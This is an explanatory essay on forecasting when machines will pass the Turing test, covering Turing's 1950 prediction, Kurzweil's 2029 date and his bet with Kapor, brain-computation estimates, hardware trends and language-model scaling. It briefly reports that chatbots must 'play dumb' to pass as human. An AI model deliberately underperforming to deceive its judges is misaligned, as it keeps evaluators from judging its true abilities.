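# Forecasting when machines will pass the Turing test: scaling trends, Kurzweil's 2029 prediction and its critics

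## The Turing test, the 2029 date and the terms of the bet

The Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge questions unseen candidates and tries to tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 and forecast when machines would pass. The best-known forecast since then comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, who expects a machine to pass by 2029. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet on that date with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kurzweil extrapolates from the long exponential growth of computing power. Other forecasters extrapolate from a newer trend, the improvement of language models (programs trained to predict text) as engineers make them larger. Both methods raise the question of whether trends in computing power or model size can be used to predict when a machine will pass as human in conversation.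 That question is hard to answer partly because forecasters have meant quite different things by "pass".

### Turing's game and his forecast

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to answer and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he restated the game with a man in the woman's part. This is close to the form that most people now have in mind, in which one judge compares one machine with one human, the "foil".

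The judge may ask about any subject, and the candidate may bluff. Turing's sample questions include requests for a sonnet, an addition and a chess move. In his example, the candidate pauses for about thirty seconds before answering the addition question, and the answer is wrong by a hundred. Turing left many details open, including who should judge and how many rounds a fair trial would need.

Turing stated his forecast more precisely than the rules of his game. He wrote that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits play the game so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This standard is lenient, because a machine could meet it even if judges did clearly better than the 50 per cent they would get by guessing.

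Turing's reasoning behind the number resembles the later arguments. He started from estimates of the brain's storage, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end and guessed that higher thinking used only a small part of the storage, which led him to 10⁹ digits. That is about 125 megabytes, roughly 6,000 times what the Manchester computer then held. He did not think machines would need to run any faster, and he thought engineering would probably supply the storage. He considered the problem "mainly one of programming", but he had much less evidence for estimating how much work that would take. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that at this rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. He preferred a quicker method, which was to write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it.

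The first dated forecast specified how much storage a machine would need, but Turing could only hope that the software would follow. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and said that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting for the end of the century and running the experiment. By 2000 an ordinary home computer held many times 10⁹ binary digits, but no machine could converse as well as he had predicted. The question was still open in 2002, when Kurzweil and Kapor bet on whether any machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

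### How Kurzweil arrived at 2029

*Passing the Turing Test*, a piece from Kurzweil's 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, begins with two imaginary newspaper reports. In one, a computer passes and the field's old critics concede. In the other, which he thought far more likely, experts complain that the judge knew nothing about artificial intelligence and that the interview was too short. He concluded that computers would not pass on a single day, and at first he described four levels of success rather than naming a single year. At level 1, programs match people in narrow fields such as chess or diagnosis. At level 2, people rely on such programs across many fields. At level 3, a single system arguably passes the full test, but experts dispute the method. At level 4, no reasonable person familiar with the field doubts that computers can pass.

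He expected reports of level 3 in the first decade of the 2000s, followed by several decades of controversy. He placed level 4 between 2020 and 2070. He noted that Turing would then have been wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, which he called not bad for such a long-range prediction. He also remarked that the technology of 1990 was already close to level 3 if the judges were naive enough and had little enough time. This shows that he saw the weakness of short tests long before any language model was given one.

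Kurzweil narrowed the range in his next major forecast, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which includes chapters written as if from 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In the 2009 chapter, computers still fail the Turing test, but confidence is growing that they will pass it "within another one or two decades", or between 2019 and 2029.

Several secondary lists report this book differently. AGIRecord's *Ray Kurzweil*, from an online collection of failed predictions, has him forecasting that "Computers routinely pass the Turing Test" in 2019, and Prometheus Root's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a summary of the book, gives the same year. AGIRecord's quotation joins two pieces with an ellipsis. The first, about a $1,000 device matching the computing ability of the human brain, opens the book's summary of 2019. The second is not in that summary and fits badly with the 2019 chapter, where Kurzweil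 wrote that people do not yet regard automated personalities as equal to humans in subtlety, although some disagree. In his forecast for 2029, machines claim to be conscious and most people accept the claim. Most likely the lists misdated a 2029 forecast to 2019, which makes him appear to have missed a date he had not given.

From then on, Kurzweil kept the date at 2029. He bet money on it in 2002. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he predicted that computers would pass the test "by the end of the 2020s". In a 2019 talk at the COSM technology conference, he gave 2029 for both the Turing test and common-sense knowledge in computers, according to COSM's *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil we will merge with computers by 2045*. He gave 2029 again in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), but as the date for human-level intelligence.

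By 2024, Kurzweil had changed his account of how much had already happened. Wink, in a post that shares the title of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity is Nearer*, reports from the book that current chatbots have passed the test "as we once knew it" and now have to play dumb to pass as human, because they write too fast and know too much. By this account, the 2029 date applies to a more rigorous version of the test. Kurzweil's 1990 text counts against reading this as a retreat to a harder test, since it distinguished a disputed pass from an established one before either was in sight. It is harder to interpret why the date has stayed the same for 25 years. The forecast may rest on a good model, or Kurzweil may simply not have revised it.

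### The rules of the bet

The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the wager, which was meant to be its first long-term bet. Neither man can profit from it because the stakes are donations to nonprofits that the bettors choose, as Wired explained in May 2002. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) names the Electronic Frontier Foundation as the beneficiary if Kapor wins and the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor holds that no machine will have passed the test by 2029, and Kurzweil wins if one passes before the end of that year.

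In *A Wager on the Turing Test*, Kurzweil (2002) drew up the terms of the bet in consultation with Kapor. He observed that Turing had been "very specifically nonspecific" about how long the questioning should last and how sophisticated the judges and foils should be. The terms supply some of the details Turing left out.

A committee of three people runs the test. Kurzweil or his designee is one member, and Kapor or his designee is another. These two choose the third, and if they cannot agree, the Foundation appoints someone to represent a middle position. The committee then picks three judges and three human foils, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. The judges and foils must be biological people without machine enhancement, whether internal or external (such as a chatbot), and without genetic enhancement beyond the human level of 2001. The computer may use any nonbiological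 technology, including an emulation of neurons.

Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours. That makes eight hours of conversation per judge and 24 hours per trial. A session consists of at least three trials, or at least 72 hours of conversation. The foils try to respond in as human a way as they can. Candidates don't have to tell the truth and may invent a life story.

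After the interviews the computer has to meet two conditions:

- **The verdict.** Each judge declares each candidate human or machine. At least two of the three judges must take the computer for a human.
- **The ranking.** Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

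The second condition is more demanding, since the computer in effect has to seem at least as human as two of the three human foils. Suppose that two judges rank the computer 2 and the third ranks it 1, giving it a median of 2. The first two judges may well have believed it was human, which would meet the verdict condition. But if two of the foils have medians of 3 and 4, the computer beats only the remaining foil and fails. With ranks of 3, 3 and 1, its median is 3, and it can pass even though one judge ranked it least human.

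Kurzweil and Kapor required at least three trials but did not specify whether the computer had to pass all of them, most of them, or only one. Read literally, the terms might require only one pass, because the definition of passing mentions a single set of verdicts and rankings, but it is then hard to see why they asked for three trials.

The result of a session could depend heavily on how many trials the machine must pass, a rule nobody has published. Suppose a machine imitates a person so well that each judge independently ranks it and the human foils at random, and labels only the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine. It would meet both conditions in 9 trials out of 16, or about 56 per cent of the time, and could not do much better because the foils are just as convincing. Over three independent trials, it would have an 18 per cent chance of passing all three, a 59 per cent chance of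 passing at least two and a 92 per cent chance of passing at least one.

The committee makes the decision, writes the detailed procedures for each session and settles how to break its own deadlocks. The two bettors or their delegates hold two of the seats, so the third member may have a great deal of influence. The bettors can change the general rules only if they both agree and the rules prove inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent. If either bettor is unavailable, the committee can change the rules on the same grounds.

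Kurzweil, his designee, any other committee member or the Foundation may call a session at any time. A bettor or committee member who calls one must arrange the funding, except for the final session in 2029, and the Foundation need not hold more than two sessions before that. There is no sign that anyone has called one. The bet's page shows neither a session nor an outcome, and the question about the bet on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), was still open in October 2025. Participants there gave an 85 per cent chance that a machine would pass on the bet's terms before 2030.

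In 2014 news outlets reported that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old writing in his second language, and Kurzweil objected that this persona excused its mistakes, according to the news report *Ray Kurzweil and others say Turing test not passed*. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) adds that he posted a transcript of his own conversation with the program, found it lacking and did not regard the bet as decided. Kapor, who stood to lose the bet, did not accept the claim either.

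### Three meanings of "passing"

Much of the disagreement about whether machines have passed, or soon will, comes from using one word for three achievements.

The mildest standard is to deceive ordinary people in a short conversation. Turing's own forecast, which specified an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning, falls under this standard, as do the published experiments in which language models have passed. Passing is evidence about imitation, and it meets the standard Turing wrote down. However, a short conversation gives a judge little time to catch a contradiction or to pursue a subject until the candidate's knowledge runs out.

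A long test with informed and hostile judges is much harder to pass. The bet's test is close to this, but the published terms guarantee only the length. They leave the choice of judges to the committee's "best judgment" and don't require judges to know how language models work or which questions tend to expose them. The expectation of expertise comes from the essays the two men wrote for the bet, in which Kapor pictured a smart judge determined to expose the machine and Kurzweil assumed a competent one. The committee could appoint three friendly novices without breaking the rules, but that would not be the test either man had in mind.

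Forecasters also seem to treat the bet and a fully adversarial test as separate problems. Barnett's page lists a second question, on when a machine will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test". In October 2025 its median answer was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That range extends almost four years past the end of 2029, which is a little odd given the 85 per cent chance on the bet by that date. The comparison is loose because the groups differ. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) listed 524 forecasters on the bet in September 2025, while the other question had 175 a month later. But the difference is what one would expect if forecasters thought the bet's judges might not be fully adversarial.

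The most ambitious meaning is that the machine has general human-level intelligence. Kurzweil ties this closely to the long test. He thinks no tricks simpler than the methods of human intelligence could get a machine through a properly designed one, so he concludes that a pass would demonstrate fully human-level intelligence. One can accept his date and still reject this claim about what the test measures. A program trained on a vast amount of human conversation might pass a two-hour test and still be unable to do most human jobs.

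Failing the test does not show that a machine lacks intelligence either. Turing raised this objection himself. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking yet be unable to pass as a man. He called the objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. The chatbots that have to play dumb face the same difficulty, since they would otherwise give themselves away by being too capable. Forecasts of "human-level AI" can therefore be earlier or later than forecasts of a Turing test pass, even though Kurzweil gives the same year for both.

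### What the trends measure

Forecasters do not extrapolate the rate at which machines fool judges. In 2002, Kurzweil started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over the 27 years of the bet, that pace would give 13.5 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 11,600. He regards Moore's law as part of a longer exponential trend in computing.

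Forecasts based on language models use other measures. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters by running text through the network and correcting its errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a million seconds, or about twelve days, uses 10²¹ FLOP.

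The measure of success during training is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really did come next, averaged over all N tokens of the text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token | the tokens before it)

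A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, one that always gave it 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 0.01 would have a loss of 4.61. Researchers can compute loss as a single number for any model on any text, so they can plot it against parameters or training compute and extend the line.

A large part of what a judge looks for in a two-hour interview is common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people, causes and purposes that adults use without having been explicitly taught it. An adult knows that a wet towel weighs more than a dry one, and that a dinner guest who keeps glancing at the clock may want to go home. In 1990 Kurzweil had already listed vast stores of such knowledge among the requirements for his level 4. By the time of the bet he expected a machine to gain much of its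 knowledge by reading, once it had mastered basic language, but Kapor doubted that most of what people know from experience had ever been written down.

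## The case from computing power: Kurzweil's argument for 2029

Kurzweil's case for 2029 starts from an estimate of how much computing the brain does and a forecast of when computers will do as much. The essay he wrote for the bet in 2002 contains the most compact version. In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. The human brain does about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and computers will reach that speed before 2020.
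2. Growth will continue after engineers can no longer shrink transistors, because a new technology will take over, as new technologies have done several times before.
3. Neuroscientists will scan the brain in ever finer detail and work out its methods. The genome holds little information, so the brain's basic design must be compact enough for people to understand.
4. Engineers will build those methods into a machine, which will learn language and then educate itself by reading.

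Kurzweil expected the hardware to arrive at least nine years before the bet ends, which would leave time to develop the software. Critics have mostly attacked the software part of his argument, but his forecast for cheap hardware was also far off.

### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil gets his figure by multiplication. He takes 100 billion neurons, gives each of them 1,000 connections and assumes 200 calculations a second at each connection:

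10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

Kurzweil called this estimate conservatively high in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010 and personal computers by around 2020, although elsewhere in the essay he gave 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy that much computing. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, halves the estimate to 10¹⁶ and keeps the 2023 date.

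The roboticist Hans Moravec had already reached a much lower figure by scaling up from the retina. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the human retina detects edges or movement at a million points about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach this speed in the 2020s.

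Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times higher than Moravec's because he counted the activity at every connection, which comes to 200,000 calculations a second for each neuron. Moravec allowed only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he was estimating what an efficient program would need to do the same job as a large group of neurons.

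Moravec tested his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the match was close. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that fraction independently and a different fraction would have fitted a different estimate. Moravec had also given a different estimate before, of about 10¹² operations a second, which he first wrote up in 1974 and later recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

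Kurzweil argues that such errors hardly matter when growth is exponential. If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by only 3.3 years, and the 200-fold gap between his estimate and Moravec's moves it by less than eight years. This strengthens his argument, but it depends on the speed of growth. If computing power doubles every two years, the same gap moves the date by 15 years. Even Moravec's figure could be more than a Turing test requires, because a machine that only has to converse by text does not need eyes or limbs.

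### The law of accelerating returns

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that information technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of exponential growth itself rises. He attributes the growth to feedback, since engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. Any one technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as another technology takes over.

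Kurzweil counted five such technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last, and he expected it to end by 2019. He thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would then continue the growth in computing power.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moravec saw a similar acceleration in a chart of 150 machines, with a doubling time of two years after the war, 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s.

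Moravec also had a good answer to people who expected the growth to stop. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching three micrometres, experienced engineers warned that stray impurities, heat and interference between wires would soon halt progress. Manufacturers solved these problems within a few years, partly with methods that laboratories had already developed, and progress sped up.

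Kurzweil put the feedback into a simple model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then, for some constant k,

dW/dt = kW

and both quantities grow exponentially. He next added spending on computers, N, which itself grows exponentially, as eⁿᵗ. The growth of knowledge becomes

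dW/dt = k eⁿᵗ W, with the solution W = W₀ exp[(k/n)(eⁿᵗ − 1)]

Here the exponent also grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. (The formula Kurzweil printed has t² in the exponent, which grows more slowly, but his equations do lead to the double exponential he wanted.)

The weak point is the assumption that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If chip design gets harder as the easy improvements run out, growth can slow even while spending rises. Kurzweil argued that his assumption about how knowledge increases computing power was conservative, because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. He gave much less support for his assumption about how computing power increases knowledge. The charts don't settle the question, because they show that growth sped up until about 2000 but not why. *Review of Kurzweil,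 'The Singularity is Near'* adds that he seems to have cherry-picked his examples and left out the many technologies that don't fit his law.

### How many doublings the argument needs

In a talk reported by Fortune, Kurzweil gave the rule of thumb that doubling computing power every year multiplies it by 1,000 in ten years. The exact factor after ten doublings is 1,024. If power doubles every two years, the same gain takes twenty years.

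In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) wrote that the technology ahead would be "billions of times more powerful and complex" than that of the day, and on the same page he gave its growth as one doubling a year. At that rate, computing power would grow by a factor of about 134 million between 2002 and 2029 and would not reach a factor of one billion until 2032. The curve he had fitted to twentieth-century machines in 2001, in which doublings get steadily faster, also falls short, giving a factor of about 150 million between 2002 and 2029.

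He made a similar slip four years later. In KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), the transcript of a debate at MIT with the computer scientist David Gelernter, he spoke of 30 more doublings by around 2030, although only 24 years remained. Perhaps he was thinking of total computing power, which also grows as people spend more. Either way, a few extra doublings shift his date by only a few years, so the exaggeration weakens his argument much less than a mistake about how long each doubling takes would.

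### What happened to the hardware

Supercomputers passed 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2012 by theoretical peak speed, or in 2013 by speed on a standard test. Kurzweil had expected this by 2010, so he was off by only two or three years.

His forecast for cheap machines was much less accurate. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), an interview about his latest book, he said that computers did 135 billion calculations a second for each dollar. That comes to 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, about 150 times less than the 2 × 10¹⁶ he had forecast for 2023. Inflation since 2001 explains less than a factor of two of this gap.

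Moravec's forecast was more accurate. Computers capable of 10¹⁴ instructions a second for about $1,000 arrived in the 2020s, as he had predicted, if one treats his instructions and Kurzweil's calculations as roughly the same unit. He extrapolated from the same rapid growth as Kurzweil, but his target was lower and his forecast covered a whole decade.

Kurzweil's figures also conflict with his claim that growth keeps accelerating. He said in the interview that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations a second in 1939. The increase from there to 135 billion is a factor of about 19 quadrillion (he said 75 quadrillion, which does not follow from the two numbers). That is 54 doublings in the 81 years he counted, or about one every year and a half. He called the record "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means that the doubling time has stayed the same. In 2001 he had stressed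 that the line on his chart bent upwards, which showed that growth was speeding up.

Outside measurements give even longer doubling times. Hyperbolic, a cloud-computing company, reports that the research institute Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. GPUs do many calculations in parallel, and most AI now runs on them or on similar chips. The speed per dollar of the GPUs studied doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the models that machine-learning researchers commonly used. Epoch AI later found faster growth for AI chips, about 49 per cent a year from early 2023 to late 2025, or one doubling every 1.7 years. That figure weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it.

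The differences between these rates look small, but they compound over the length of the bet:

| Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold gain | Growth if it held from 2002 to 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Kurzweil's forecast) | 10 years | 134 million times |
| 1.7 years (AI chips, 2023–2025) | 17 years | 60,000 times |
| 2 years (Moore's law) | 20 years | 11,600 times |
| 2.46 years (GPUs, 2006–2021) | 25 years | 2,000 times |

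Some measurements leave out gains that matter for AI. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart that draws on Epoch AI's data, counts 32-bit arithmetic, whereas AI training typically uses less precise calculations that run faster. It also leaves out software improvements, which would add to the gains, and the cost of electricity and cooling, which would reduce them. Kurzweil foresaw part of this, expecting the calculations needed to imitate neurons to cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones, a saving he equated with about six years of progress. But he had already included that saving when he arrived at 2023, so it can't also account for the missed date.

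Kurzweil's own description of Moore's law suggests why growth fell short. He wrote that each time the number of transistors doubled, the circuits also ran twice as fast. Together these gains quadruple computing power every two years, which is the same as doubling it every year. Chipmakers lost most of the gain in speed in the mid-2000s, when heat stopped them from raising clock speeds much further. Chips improved unusually fast in the late 1990s, when both men were drawing their charts.

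The idea that a new technology takes over when an old one falters has held up better. Chipmakers went on adding transistors after 2019, though more slowly and at greater cost, and GPUs became the main source of growth for AI. Kurzweil was right that computers would become massively parallel, like the brain. However, GPUs are still silicon chips, so they extended the fifth technology on his list rather than replacing it with a sixth.

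Total computing power has grown much faster than computing power per dollar. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. Gains in computing power per dollar account for a factor of only about 1.5, so higher spending must account for the remaining factor of about 2.2. Kurzweil's model did include rising spending, but spending can't grow this fast for decades because it would outgrow the economy.

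### Where the software was supposed to come from

Kurzweil accepted the objection that a computer as fast as a brain cannot hold a conversation until somebody knows how to program it. He wrote in 2001 that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and in Edge's *The Singularity* he described the software as the more controversial part of his forecast.

Kurzweil thought the "most compelling scenario" was to copy the design of the brain. Researchers would slice and scan frozen brains, improve scanners for living ones, and turn the data into working models of each region. This route appealed to him partly because he thought a machine would need emotional intelligence to pass a Turing test, and he considered that the most complex thing people do. He also believed the machine would have to surpass human intelligence, because it would need to defend an invented life story, which even people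 find harder than defending a true one.

Kurzweil applied the same exponential reasoning to neuroscience. In the 2006 debate he said that the resolution of brain scans and the amount of data about the brain were both doubling every year. Researchers had modelled about 20 of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected them to model the rest within 20 years. He answered people who saw little progress by citing the Human Genome Project, which had done only 1 per cent of its work by the halfway point and still finished on time. Seven doublings do turn 1 per cent into more than 100, but the genome project had a known number of letters to read, whereas nobody knows how much there is to understand about the brain. AI Impacts notes in its reconstruction of the 2005 book that Kurzweil argued the software would develop fast but did not compare its speed with that of hardware or measure it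 in years, so it is unclear why the software should be ready in time.

Kurzweil's brain forecasts have not come true. Computerwoche listed his prediction that computers would simulate the entire human brain by 2025, but neuroscientists still have no working simulation of one. The 20 years he gave for the regional models run out in 2026. His schedule was also tight by his own estimates. In 2001 he wrote that the most practical way to capture every important detail of the brain would be to send billions of microscopic robots through its blood vessels, and he expected that technology by 2030, just after the bet ends.

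Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the task is manageable. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetition, and one sequence occurs about 300,000 times. He estimated that compression would reduce it to between 30 and 50 million bytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, at least two million for each of those bytes, so the genome cannot specify them one by one. It must contain rules for building and repeating simpler structures, which experience then adjusts.

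This limits how much information the inherited design can contain. But a short design may still be very hard to discover, and the genome produces a brain only with the help of a living cell, a body and years of experience. We can infer little from the genome's size about how long it will take to understand what it does.

Kurzweil also planned for machines to learn by reading. In 2001 he wrote that engineers could train massively parallel neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language and absorb the knowledge in documents. He expected computers to read on their own by the 2010s, after which people could have them read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. He agreed with Kapor that some human experience isn't written down, and considered this Kapor's most compelling argument, but replied that machines would also learn by dealing with people and watching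 them interact online.

### Right for the wrong reasons?

Engineers built the machines that can now hold a conversation by training neural networks on text, and did not need a map of the brain to do it. Kurzweil's forecast therefore looks better than it did in 2002, although his explanation of how it would come true looks worse.

On one reading, computing power was the bottleneck, and the choice of software approach mattered little. Moravec's history supports this. He observed that carefully hand-coded programs worked best on slow computers, while programs that learned from examples did better on faster ones. In the late 1980s, when common machines ran at about 10 million instructions a second, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 million, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition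 followed a similar path.

If this pattern is general, a forecaster doesn't need to know how the software will work. Researchers will find some way to use the extra power, most likely by having machines learn from data. Moravec expected large computers, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than those in robots, to process the training data and pass the results to many cheaper machines. Companies now do something close to this when they train a language model once and run many copies of it. Kurzweil also deserves some credit for describing neural networks that would read the world's literature. The genome argument fits language models fairly well too, because the program that trains a model is short compared with what the model learns from the text.

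The other reading is that the forecast came close by luck. Kurzweil tied his date to cheap hardware with the capacity of the brain and to models of how the brain works. Neither arrived on time, but machines became good at conversation before 2029. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 1.7 years, it will not reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second until the mid-2030s. If progress had depended on that threshold, conversational machines should have arrived after 2029.

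The $1,000 price turned out to be irrelevant, because a company can afford to spend heavily on training if millions of people then use the result. The best reason for caring about the price was Moravec's argument that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to make one artificial human when real ones are plentiful and cheap. But he also remarked that trained software can be copied, which undermines that argument.

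The general claim therefore holds up better than the calculation. Cheap computing was necessary, and Kurzweil and Moravec both saw early that learning would replace hand-written rules. But nobody could have used their method to tell whether machines that converse would arrive in 2020 or in 2035. Their brain estimates differ by a factor of 200, which alone shifts the date by almost 19 years at the slowest rate in the table. Moravec himself did not think machines would match human intelligence as soon as the hardware was available. In the magazine article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines running at his 10¹⁴ instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, decades after such computers became cheap.

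### Kurzweil's present position

In June 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI forecasts, took an interview to mean that Kurzweil had moved his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) back to perhaps 2032. Marcus (2024) then published a correction that Kurzweil had emailed him. Kurzweil wrote that he had neither revised nor redefined his prediction and still expected AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can" by 2029. He explained that he had meant only that writing as well as the best human poets was a higher standard and might take longer.

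In a Science Friday interview that month, he gave the same year for the Turing test and added that it would probably happen sooner. He explained why he had been right in simpler terms than in 2002, crediting his chart of computing power per dollar and not mentioning brain scanning as a source of software. He also said he had estimated that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations a second, and that this would happen in 2029. That is one 20,000th of his 2001 estimate, and by his own figures about $7 of hardware could already perform that many. He may have misspoken, but if he meant it, the hardware for his forecast was ready long ago and the date must depend on something other than hardware.

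Kurzweil's position among forecasters has changed more than his predicted date. By his account, the typical expert at a 2006 conference thought a machine would pass the Turing test in about 50 years, while he expected it in about 25. By 2024 he could point to people, including Elon Musk, who expected human-level AI sooner than he did.

In a Moonshots podcast interview summarized in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, Kurzweil disagreed with Musk's date of 2026. He expected many things by then to "remind us of AGI", but thought people would not be convinced until 2027 or 2028 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2029. He seems to be predicting when people will generally agree that machines have succeeded, which is close to the level 4 he described in 1990. A chart of computing power is poor evidence for that, because agreement also depends on how hard people test the machines and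 what they are willing to accept.

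## The case from larger language models: what a thousandfold increase in parameters would buy

Kurzweil's chart tracks how much computation a dollar buys but doesn't show what programs will be able to do with it. In 2020, forecasters gained a trend in the performance of the programs themselves. OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. It performed much better than GPT-2, and its loss was about what researchers had expected from the results of smaller models. People asked what another hundredfold or thousandfold increase would do, and several tried to calculate how large a model would have to be to match a human.

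### Why GPT-3 invited extrapolation

A few months before GPT-3, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that a model's loss falls smoothly as its parameters, training data and training compute grow. The relationship is a power law, so each tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same percentage, which for compute is about 10 per cent. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as network depth made little difference.

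In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and tested them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that average accuracy on 42 of these benchmarks rose with model size, and rose fastest when the model saw a few worked examples before each question.

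The largest model could also do things that nobody had specifically trained it to do, such as adding three-digit numbers, unscrambling words and using an invented word in a sentence. GPT-2 had shown little of this ability, and OpenAI had not redesigned the model to produce it. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop where participants found it remarkable that such abilities had come from merely enlarging the model and its training data. Several expected the trend to continue for much larger models. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but OpenAI also trained it on 14 times as much text (570 gigabytes, up from 40), so comparing the two models can't show what parameters do alone.

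The human brain seemed to offer a target for parameter counts. A parameter is a little like a connection between neurons, since both set how strongly one unit affects another, though nobody knows how many parameters it takes to do what one connection does. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, the number Kurzweil had used in his own estimate. That is about 570 times GPT-3's parameter count. Another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would give about 20 trillion parameters, and a further fivefold increase would match the brain's number of connections.

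### The scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen drew the boldest conclusion from GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he argued that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they need only train ever larger networks on ever more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many different examples. He called this the strong scaling hypothesis and cited the human brain as a parallel, since it looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. He attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, whose researchers, in his view, expected to need both large networks and the right algorithm for each part of the mind.

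Gwern uses arithmetic to argue that a larger network would understand more instead of just memorising more. Memorising sums is easy at first, and a network could store tens of thousands of them in the space it would need for a general method of addition. But it can't store every sum that appears in a large part of the internet. Given enough examples, the most compact way to predict them all is to do the addition. A small network, or one trained on little data, never learns the general method.

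Gwern made the same argument about common sense, using a rough account of how a model improves during training. He measured its error in bits per character, which is the loss in base-2 logarithms, averaged over characters instead of tokens. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces it to about 5, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few sentences at a time. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits. He thought the remaining gap consisted of hard cases, such as knowing that ice cream in a freezer won't melt, remembering which characters are dead, or following the schemes of a dozen people at dinner.

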